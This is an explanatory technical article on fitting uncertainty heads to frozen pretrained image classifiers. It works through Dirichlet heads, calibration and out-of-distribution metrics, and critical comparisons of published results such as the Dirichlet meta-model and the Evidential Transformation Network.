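# Adding an uncertainty head to a pretrained network without retraining the feature extractor

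## What is replaced, what stays frozen, and how the result is measured

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The feature extractor, or backbone, is much larger and turns an image into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the image's features. The head is often a single linear layer that turns the features into one score per class. Training the backbone takes most of the computation, so engineers often start from a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images, keep its backbone unchanged, and fit a new head for their own purpose.

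The new head can output the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a plain prediction, which gives each prediction an uncertainty estimate. Pretrained networks typically lack a reliable one, as Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidential Transformation Network*. This approach is attractive because the backbone needs no further training, but it is risky because the head can use only features that were learned for a different purpose.

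### The backbone and the head

In symbols, a classifier with $K$ classes computes

$$z = f(x), \qquad \ell = Wz + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^{\ell_1} + \dots + e^{\ell_K}}.$$

The backbone $f$ maps the input $x$ to the feature vector $z$. The head's weights $W$ and $b$ turn $z$ into $K$ logits, the unnormalised class scores, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several such networks before and after removing the output layer, all trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. ResNet-18, a small network with 512 features, shrinks from 11.7 million parameters to 11.2 million. The much larger ViT-H/14 goes from 633.5 million to 632.2 million, so its head holds about 0.2% of the parameters.

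Suppose a network has to tell cats, foxes and dogs apart, and an image produces the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so softmax gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 4.6 to every logit raises the exponentials to roughly 700, 200 and 100, but the output stays the same because softmax keeps only the ratios. If the exponentials were counts of similar training images with each label, softmax would give the same output for ten images as for a thousand. (In an ordinary classifier they are not counts, and the usual training loss doesn't push them to become counts, because it also depends only on the ratios.) *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) describes softmax as a point estimate in this sense, and replaces the single probability vector with a distribution over probability vectors.

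An uncertainty head supplies the missing part. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, define it as a function that takes the features and returns both a prediction and an uncertainty estimate. Three designs recur:

- A Dirichlet head outputs one positive number per class, which together define a distribution over class probabilities. The parameters (7, 2, 1) and (700, 200, 100) have the same mean, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the sum of the parameters, the concentration, is 10 in one case and 1,000 in the other, and the larger sum pins the probabilities down far more tightly.
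- A Gaussian over logits gives each class score a mean and a variance. Drawing several sets of logits and passing each through softmax produces a spread of probability vectors.
- A Gaussian over a target value serves regression, where the output is a quantity such as a distance. The head might return 4.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty in two. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data: a blurred photo that could show either a fox or a dog stays ambiguous however many other photos the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and most authors expect it to shrink as training data accumulate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives the standard decomposition, which in simplified notation reads

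$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}\,H(Y \mid J) + I(J; Y).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, $Y$ is the label, and $J$ is the unknown process that generates labels. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if $J$ were known. The second term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between $J$ and $Y$.

If two models fit the training data equally well and both give a new photo a 50% chance of being a fox and a 50% chance of being a dog, the total entropy is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If instead one model puts 90% on fox and the other puts 90% on dog, the average is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit, but each model alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between the models and count as epistemic.

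A single softmax vector cannot provide this split. Zargarbashi and colleagues built a toy problem with three overlapping clouds of points and moved a test point from the middle of the three, through one cloud and out the far side. Softmax entropy, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 in the middle, fell to 0.32 at the centre of the cloud, and rose to 0.99 far beyond it. The three labels were almost equally likely in the middle, while at the far end the true label was certain but the model had no data. Their estimate of model uncertainty did separate the two places, at 0.166 in the middle and 0.37 at the far end. The toy model's softmax output flattens away from the data because its features fade to zero there, but many real models are less favourable, and a deep network's output is not guaranteed to flatten even that much.

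The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* argues that more data of the same sort may leave some epistemic uncertainty in place, and the appendix to *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring an additional feature of each input can reduce uncertainty that had looked aleatoric. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. This view suits frozen networks well, because more labelled examples can improve a head but cannot restore a distinction that the backbone has already discarded (feature collapse, in the extreme case). Training only the head may therefore fail to remove uncertainty that retraining the whole network might remove.

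### How much of the network to train

Keeping the backbone frozen is one position on a range.

| Approach | What training changes | What each new task adds to storage | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Nothing | Nothing | Unchanged |
| New head on frozen features | The head | The head | Unchanged |
| LoRA | Small added matrices, and usually the head | Those matrices and the head | Changed |
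| Full fine-tuning | All weights, starting from the pretrained ones | A complete network | Changed |
| Training from scratch | All weights, starting from random ones | A complete network | Learned anew |

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, also leaves the original weights frozen. It replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially gives the same outputs as the pretrained one. After training, $BA$ can be added into $W_0$ so that the model runs at its original speed. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions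 would take about 354 gigabytes including the shared model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Although LoRA changes few parameters, it alters the output of the layers that contain them and of every layer above. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.9973 for final-layer representations under LoRA and 0.9902 under full fine-tuning. LoRA changes the features less, but a head fitted to the old features still may not work on the new ones.

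Another advantage of freezing the entire backbone is that the features need computing only once, because the same image always yields the same vector. The head can then train on the stored vectors without the backbone in memory. For 50,000 images with 512 four-byte features each, the vectors take up about 100 megabytes. *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this method to compare heads on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each head trains in seconds instead of hours, and because all the heads receive identical features, any difference in accuracy or calibration must come from the heads.

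Caching works only if the backbone is deterministic and the inputs are fixed, which rules out fresh random crops of each image at every step. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which stores the outputs of frozen layers in language models, notes that filling the cache takes as much compute as running the whole network over the data, so caching saves nothing when training lasts only one epoch. LoRA allows less caching because, according to *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), only the outputs of layers below the first adapted one can be reused, and frozen layers above it must still pass gradients backwards.

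For the same reason, the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to training time. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review that includes its own experiment on 6,163 three-dimensional images of lung nodules, compares head-only training with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning trained 46.3 million parameters, about 350 times as many as the head's 131,329, but took only about 2.8 times as long (73 minutes versus 26). One would expect this ratio if the backbone still processed every image in each of the 20 rounds of training.

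### Three meanings of "preserved"

Authors often write that a method preserves the pretrained model, which can mean that the features are unchanged, that the predictions are unchanged, or that accuracy on some new task is as good as retraining would have given.

Freezing the feature extractor keeps its features identical, but the freeze has to include the running averages in any batch-normalisation layers. These layers, common in image networks, keep running averages of the data that pass through them, and in training mode those averages go on changing even when no weight does.

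Freezing the features does not guarantee identical predictions. Predictions stay identical if the old head stays in place and the new one only adds an uncertainty estimate. The predicted class also stays the same if the new step keeps the logits in the same order, but a small change can break that order. Adding a bias of 1.5 to the fox logit in the example above raises it from 0.69 to 2.19, past the cat's 1.95, so the prediction flips even though the features are unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that among linear rescalings of the logits, only temperature scaling never changes a predicted class. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that averaging over several plausible sets of weights generally gives a different output from the original model's, so it does not guarantee the same predictions either.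 Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, preserve the point prediction by replacing the network's activation functions with random functions whose mean exactly equals the original activation.

Only an experiment can show whether training a head on frozen features will match the accuracy of full fine-tuning on a new task. In the lung-nodule comparison, head-only training reached an AUROC (defined below) of 0.595 and full fine-tuning reached 0.900, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The frozen features were unchanged but nearly useless to that head. One dataset is not enough to establish a general rule, and the same review cites evidence that full fine-tuning sometimes does worse than training only a head, for instance when the pretrained features already suit the task.

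### Scoring the probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it picks, matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made the expected calibration error, or ECE, their main measure of how far a network falls short:

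$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The formula sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Here is the calculation for ten invented predictions.

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
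|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 0.00 | 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70 | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90, 0.91, 0.95, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.94 | 4 of 5 (0.80) | 0.14 | 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.16. The middle bin is underconfident and the top bin overconfident, but the absolute values hide this difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a signed version, mean confidence minus accuracy. Here that is 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02, which is close to zero because the two errors nearly cancel. ECE is also fragile on small samples like this one. If one of the three middle predictions had been wrong, the ECE would have dropped from 0.16 to 0.08, and the extra mistake would have made the classifier appear better calibrated.

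A model can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. If half of all photos show cats, a model that answers "50% cat" every time has an ECE of zero but is useless. Two other scores penalise such a model because they are computed from the probabilities for each individual case. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the average of $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct class. The Brier score sums the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and its true value (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), then averages these sums over the cases.

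For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), if the photo shows a cat, the NLL is 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If it shows a dog, they are 2.30 and 1.34. The Brier score never exceeds 2, but the NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate it. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best score on average by predicting the true probabilities. Neither score necessarily improves when accuracy does. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, they found that test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period when the NLL got worse.

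Out-of-distribution detection, which uses an uncertainty score to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, needs a different kind of measure. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, as the alarm threshold varies. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. If familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and unfamiliar ones score 0.4 and 0.8, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

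AUPR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of unfamiliar inputs caught). Random guessing always gives an AUROC of 0.5, but its AUPR equals the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test set, such as 0.01 if one in a hundred is unfamiliar. An AUPR figure is therefore hard to interpret without that proportion. Both measures use only the order of the scores, so a head can do well on either and still be badly calibrated.

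### What a new head has to beat

Temperature scaling, the least computationally demanding remedy for overconfidence, divides every logit by a single number $T$. With $T = 2$, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 soften to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. To choose $T$, one runs the trained network on labelled examples held out from training and picks the value that gives the lowest NLL. This one-dimensional search takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%, and that of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%.

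More flexible corrections did not do better. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear layer to the logits, raised the ECE of that CIFAR-100 network to 25.49%. It has 10,100 parameters for a hundred classes, and only 5,000 held-out images were available to fit them. Fitting an elaborate uncertainty head on a small held-out set carries the same risk. Mattei and Loureiro point out that temperature scaling can also fail. If the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and scaling makes the model more confident. They suggest forbidding any temperature below 1.

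It is therefore very easy for a new head to be better calibrated than raw softmax, so the fair comparison is with softmax after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling applies the same $T$ to every input, familiar or not, and still outputs a single probability vector. A new head can improve mostly on these two limitations.

Two methods that require more computation are often compared with it. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains several networks separately and averages their predictions, which multiplies the computation needed for both training and use. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same input while randomly switching off some of its units, and treats the spread of the answers as epistemic uncertainty. To avoid the computation of these repeated passes, *FoMo X* (2026) trains a small head on a frozen network to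 predict the spread in a single pass.

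## A Dirichlet head on the features of an ImageNet classifier

In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022) attached a Dirichlet head to several frozen classifiers, including a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used to classify photos into ten new classes. Their head separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than a retrained last layer did. However, much of that improvement came from the number of layers the head drew on, and some of the accuracies are so low that the comparison should be treated with caution.

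### The Dirichlet distribution

For $K$ classes, a Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter per class, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$. Its density at a vector of class probabilities $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c \Gamma(\alpha_c)} \prod_c \pi_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers, and the fraction only makes the total probability equal one. The sum $\alpha_0$ is the concentration. The mean and variance of each class probability are

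$$m_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\pi_c) = \frac{m_c(1 - m_c)}{\alpha_0 + 1}.$$

When every parameter equals 1, the density is flat, so all probability vectors are equally likely. Larger parameters concentrate the density around the mean, and parameters below 1 move it towards the corners, where a single class has nearly all the probability.

Suppose a head for cats, foxes and dogs outputs the Dirichlet parameters (2, 1, 1) for one photo and (20, 10, 10) for another. Both give the same mean class probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The variance of the cat probability is 0.25/5 = 0.05 for the first photo and 0.25/41, or about 0.006, for the second. The standard deviations are therefore 0.22 and 0.08, so a true cat probability of 0.7 would be unremarkable for the first photo but rather surprising for the second.

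Researchers read several uncertainty scores from a Dirichlet. Here they are for the two photos.

| Score | (2, 1, 1) | (20, 10, 10) | More uncertain when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean | 1.50 bits | 1.50 bits | Higher |
| Maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | Lower |
| Mutual information | 0.30 bits | 0.035 bits | Higher |
| Differential entropy | −0.96 nats | −2.64 nats | Higher |
| Concentration | 4 | 40 | Lower |

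Entropy and maximum probability depend only on the mean, so they are the same for both photos. Shen and colleagues use them to measure total uncertainty and the other three to measure epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. For the first photo, it is 1.50 − 1.20 = 0.30 bits. The spread of the Dirichlet replaces the disagreement between models in the earlier example. Differential entropy measures how spread out the density is, and it can be negative because it behaves like the logarithm of a volume.

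Evidential deep learning began in 2018 with *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. The paper used subjective logic, a formal theory of opinions based on limited evidence, to turn a network's outputs into amounts of evidence for each class, which then determine the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Malinin and Gales proposed prior networks the same year. Chun and colleagues describe these as a Bayesian version of evidential deep learning that also separates out the uncertainty due to a shift in the data.

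Both methods train the whole network. Gast and Roth (2018) did the same in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*. They replaced softmax with a Dirichlet layer and reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary network. So a Dirichlet output doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy when every layer can adapt to it.

### How the head works

Shen and colleagues call their head a meta-model because it is trained on the internal features of another model. It takes features from several depths of the frozen network, generally fewer than five. In VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, it uses the outputs of the pooling layers, which shrink the image's representation step by step.

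Each depth has its own branch of fully connected layers, which repeatedly halve the number of features until one number per class remains. A final linear layer combines the branches into $K$ outputs $g_1, \dots, g_K$, whose exponentials are the Dirichlet parameters, $\alpha_c = e^{g_c}$. The head uses several depths, as some density-based methods do, because early layers respond to edges and textures and late layers to whole objects. An unfamiliar image may resemble the training data at one depth but is unlikely to do so at all of them.

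The mean of this Dirichlet is $e^{g_c}$ divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is exactly the softmax formula. Adding 4.6 to every output still leaves the class probabilities alone, but it now multiplies the concentration by 100, and the value of the training loss changes as well. For an image with correct class $y$, training maximises

$$\psi(\alpha_y) - \psi(\alpha_0) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\bigr).$$

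Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is the derivative of $\ln \Gamma$ and grows roughly like a logarithm. The formula comes from variational inference, which uses the closest member of a simpler family to approximate a distribution that is too hard to compute.

The likelihood term, $\psi(\alpha_y) - \psi(\alpha_0)$, is the average log-probability of the correct class over the Dirichlet. If the photo shows a cat, the term equals −0.83 for (2, 1, 1) and −0.71 for (20, 10, 10), and it approaches $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ as the concentration grows with the mean held fixed. If the photo shows a dog, which has a mean probability of only 0.25, the higher concentration still improves the term, from −1.83 to −1.42. The likelihood term alone would therefore increase the concentration without limit.

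The penalty term stops this. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the head's Dirichlet is from the flat one. The divergence is 0.27 for (2, 1, 1) and 1.94 for (20, 10, 10). Which of the two scores higher depends on the penalty's weight $\lambda$. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With that weight, the cat photo scores −0.86 under the flatter distribution, (2, 1, 1), and −0.90 under the sharper one, (20, 10, 10). They used 0.001 for all their CIFAR and transfer experiments, and with that weight the sharper distribution scores higher, at −0.71 against −0.83.

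If a kind of image has label probabilities $p_c$, the objective is highest at $\alpha_c = 1 + p_c/\lambda$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.001$, the ideal concentration is 1,010 for every image in the training distribution, whether clear or blurred. The training set contains no unfamiliar images, so nothing in the loss directly lowers the concentration for them. Any drop must come from how the head generalises, and Chun and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether such a drop measures epistemic uncertainty at all.

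This makes the choice of when to stop training unusually important. Engineers normally stop when the loss on held-out validation images starts to rise, but Shen and colleagues found that this rule worked poorly for uncertainty, perhaps because the most accurate head may already be overconfident. They set aside 20% of the training images and made damaged copies of them by shuffling pixels, blurring and changing the contrast. They then stopped training when the head's uncertainty score best separated the damaged images from the clean ones. The method needs no outside data. Training the head on VGG-16 for five epochs took 66.5 seconds on one graphics card, compared with several hours for training a whole network.

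### Moving from ImageNet to ten new classes

For the transfer experiment, Shen and colleagues downloaded a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained heads on two smaller datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and STL10 has 96-by-96-pixel photos in ten similar classes. The ImageNet head has the wrong classes for both tasks, so the new head has to predict the class as well as estimate the uncertainty. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing.

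The table compares a retrained last layer, the multi-layer head trained with cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), and the same head trained with the Dirichlet loss. AUROC is in percent, and each figure is the best among the scores reported for that head.

| Head on frozen ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | STL10 accuracy | STL10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained last layer | 65.0% | 74.8 | 48.1% | 89.2 |
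| Several layers, cross-entropy | 86.3% | 85.0 | 48.0% | 88.9 |
| Several layers, Dirichlet loss | 86.6% | 92.0 | 47.2% | 91.8 |

On CIFAR-10, switching to several layers raised accuracy by 21.3 points. The Dirichlet loss added 0.3, no more than the variation between runs. For detection, the extra layers raised the AUROC by 10.2 points, and the Dirichlet loss raised it by another 7.0. Part of that 7.0 came from changing the score. With entropy, which is available for both losses, the Dirichlet loss raised the AUROC from 85.0 to 89.9, and switching to differential entropy raised it to 92.0.

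The improvement on STL10 was smaller and did not depend on the epistemic scores. Entropy gave 91.8, differential entropy 91.7 and mutual information 90.2. The Dirichlet loss apparently produced a somewhat better mean, but the spread around the mean did not improve detection further.

These accuracies are low. A linear probe on the last-layer features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 usually reaches about 90% on CIFAR-10 and well over 90% on STL10, if the photos are enlarged to roughly the size used in training, typically 224 by 224 pixels. The best head in the table falls a few points short of that on CIFAR-10, and all three heads get only about half the usual accuracy on STL10.

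Image size is a likely cause. Shen and colleagues resized images to 32 by 32 pixels in their detection experiments. ResNet-50 shrinks its input by a factor of 32 in each direction, so its last layer reduces an image of that size to a single position instead of the usual 7 by 7 grid. If the transfer experiment used the same size, the last layer would have held little information about each image, and the earlier layers, which keep more positions, would have had an advantage that might disappear with larger images. The jump from 65.0% to 86.3% is therefore weak evidence that a last-layer head is inadequate in general.

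The comparison between the two losses is more reliable, because both heads used the same layers of the same network. But it does not show how much accuracy is lost by freezing the feature extractor, because Shen and colleagues did not fine-tune the full network on the target task. Their "FineTune" baseline retrains only the last layer.

### Several layers or one

Shen and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the results concern a network whose features already fit the task. The unfamiliar images in the table are from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

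| Head on frozen VGG-16 | Score | SVHN AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | Entropy | 86.4 |
| Last layer retrained with cross-entropy | Entropy | 93.0 |
| Dirichlet head on the last layer only | Mutual information | 90.6 |
| Several layers, cross-entropy | Entropy | 94.2 |
| Several layers, Dirichlet loss | Entropy | 96.3 |
| Several layers, Dirichlet loss | Mutual information | 100.0 |
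| The same, with 10% of the data | Mutual information | 99.9 |

A Dirichlet head on the last layer alone did worse than an ordinary last layer that Shen and colleagues retrained with their stopping rule. The Dirichlet loss helped only when the head used several layers. A plausible explanation is that the last layer of a network trained on ten classes has lost much of the information that distinguishes a house number from a truck, while the earlier layers still contain it.

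The gap between one layer and several was narrower on some other datasets. On LSUN, a set of indoor scenes, one layer scored 91.2 by mutual information and several layers scored 95.2, with a spread between runs of less than one point. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the full head's score on LSUN was 81.9 (standard deviation 4.7), barely above the original classifier's 80.1.

Cutting the training data to a tenth hardly changed the score for mutual information, but the score for entropy fell from 96.3 to 90.0 and varied by 7 points between runs. The head did little to help detect its own mistakes on familiar images. Its best AUROC on this task was 92.2 on CIFAR-10 and 85.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.1 and 87.2 for the original classifier.

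### Does stopping on noisy images distort the results?

One of the test sets in these experiments consists of CIFAR-10 test images that Shen and colleagues blurred, shuffled and changed in contrast. They had stopped training when the head was best at detecting these same three kinds of corruption on other images, so its AUROC of 100.0 on this test set (against 85.9 for the original classifier) does not come from an independent test.

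The overlap cannot explain all of the results, because the head also scored 100.0 on SVHN and 98.1 on TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photos, and neither resembles shuffled or blurred CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, it scored lower on the corrupted images (90.8) than on SVHN (94.3). Leaving out the corrupted set would not change the ranking of the heads. But the ablations do not include the full Dirichlet head with ordinary stopping, so we don't know how much the stopping rule contributed to the other results.

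Later attempts to reproduce the head are a greater reason for caution. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model*, ran it ten times with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. Its mean AUROC was 78.8, with a 95% interval from 62.5 to 95.1, compared with 82.0 for the original network's confidence. Its accuracy averaged 76.3%, compared with 93.3% for the original network. Where the classes have not changed, it seems safer to keep the old head for predictions and use the Dirichlet head only for uncertainty.

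Barker and colleagues also tried training the head on increasingly noisy images with their usual labels, and the AUROC fell to 56.0, close to guessing. Their own method, which softens the labels towards "any class" as the noise increases, reached 89.4. Using noisy images only to decide when to stop training is much milder, since the images never enter the loss. Barker and colleagues also measured calibration, which Shen and colleagues did not. On MNIST, the original network was overconfident, with a smoothed calibration error of 0.317, and the Dirichlet head was underconfident, with an error of 0.193.

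Chun and colleagues trained the head on 5% of CIFAR-10 and found similar instability. With mutual information as the uncertainty measure, its AUPR on SVHN was 75.4, with a standard deviation of 11.5. The head failed outright on ImageNet, where data were scarce relative to its size. Although AUPR and AUROC are not comparable, and the studies used different base networks and amounts of data, a standard deviation of 11.5 fits poorly with the 0.2 that Shen and colleagues reported for a head trained on 10% of the data. The near-perfect results probably depend on details of the set-up that do not transfer easily to other set-ups.

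### A 2026 version with balanced layers

A head that can use several layers may still rely on only one. *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Uncertainty Quantification* (Bala, Chauhan and Sethi, 2026) adds a loss term that discourages this. Each layer's features get a trainable weight, the weights are normalised to shares $p_\ell$ that sum to one, and the added term lowers the loss as the entropy $-\sum_\ell p_\ell \ln p_\ell$ rises. With four layers, the entropy ranges from 0, when one layer has all the weight, to 1.39, when the shares are equal. The head has about 0.8 million parameters and trains in under four hours on a single graphics card.

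They tested it on two frozen ResNet-18 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on BACH, a set of microscope images of breast tissue. The table gives the AUROC in percent for each score.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Original network, entropy | New head, entropy | New head, maximum probability | New head, mutual information | New head, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
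| ImageNet | SVHN | 88.2 | 84.0 | 91.4 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 84.1 | 79.1 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 82.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-C (corrupted photos) | 95.3 | 88.6 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 97.0 |
| BACH | HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 71 | 86 | 96 | 95 | 88 |
| BACH | BreakHIS (other breast tissue) | 44 | 99 | 87 | 67 | 98 |

Mutual information was the best score in all three ImageNet tests but the worst on BreakHIS, where entropy was best. On ImageNet, entropy from the new head did worse than entropy from the original network. The large gains therefore depend on choosing the right score, and in practice users have to choose it before knowing what unfamiliar images the network will receive.

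Using several layers helped again, as removing the extra ones lowered detection on HAM10000 by up to 8 points. An earlier version without the entropy term scored 87 on that dataset by mutual information, compared with 95 with the term. But Bala and colleagues trained on noisy versions of the familiar images, so the 99.9 on ImageNet-C, a test made of artificially damaged photos, is even less independent than the corrupted-image result from 2022. They report no ECE, NLL or Brier score. A companion paper by Bala, Ganatra and Sethi (2026), *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Post Hoc Uncertainty*, reports that calibration also improved.

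## Turning a frozen classifier's own logits into a Dirichlet

The Dirichlet meta-model predicts the class itself, so it can lose accuracy that the pretrained network already had. Chun and colleagues' Evidential Transformation Network (ETN), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, avoids this by keeping the old head. It multiplies the head's logits by a positive number chosen for each input, then converts the result into Dirichlet parameters. Neither step can change the predicted class. ETN also ranked predictions by uncertainty better than most of the methods it was compared with, although several of those performed too badly for the margins to mean much.

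### Why cross-entropy leaves the concentration open

Dirichlet parameters must be positive, but logits can be negative. ETN therefore passes each logit through softplus, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, which is close to zero for very negative numbers and close to $x$ for large positive ones. It then adds a constant $b$.

With three classes and $b = 1$, a network that gives the correct class a logit of 10 and the other two 0 has a concentration of 14.4. A second network that gives the correct class 0 and the other two −10 has a concentration of 3.7. Both have a cross-entropy loss of 0.00009. As the gap between the logits widens, both losses approach zero, but the first concentration grows without limit while the second stays at 3.7. Chun and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that an ordinary classifier's logits can imply almost any concentration, and that each input needs its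 own correction.

Multiplying the logits does not fully address the problem shown in the proof. The two networks differ only by a shift of 10 in every logit, which softmax ignores and multiplication cannot undo. With logits of 0, −10 and −10, the concentration stays at about 3.7 however large the multiplier is. This limitation probably matters less in practice, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss sums to zero over the classes, so training tends to leave the average logit near where it started.

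### A separate scale for each input

In the notation used so far, with features $z$ and logits $\ell$, the Dirichlet parameters are

$$\alpha_k = \mathrm{softplus}(A\,\ell_k) + b, \qquad A \sim \mathrm{Gamma}\bigl(s(z), r(z)\bigr).$$

A Gamma distribution covers the positive numbers, and its shape $s$ and rate $r$ determine where it peaks and how wide it is. Two small networks take the last hidden state $z$ as input and output $s$ and $r$. Each network has two layers with 256 hidden units for images, and three layers with 512 for language models. ETN draws 20 values of $A$ from the Gamma distribution, forms a Dirichlet from each and averages the class probabilities. The backbone runs only once, because the draws affect nothing before the logits. Using more than ten draws improved results only slightly.

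Here is the calculation for logits of 4, 1 and 0 with $b = 1$.

| $A$ | Dirichlet parameters | Concentration | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.02, 2.31, 1.69 | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 13.00, 4.05, 1.69 | 18.7 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 41.00, 11.00, 1.69 | 53.7 | 0.76 |

The classes have the same order in every row because $A$ is positive, softplus is increasing, and $b$ is the same for every class. Averaging over draws preserves this order because all the draws share it.

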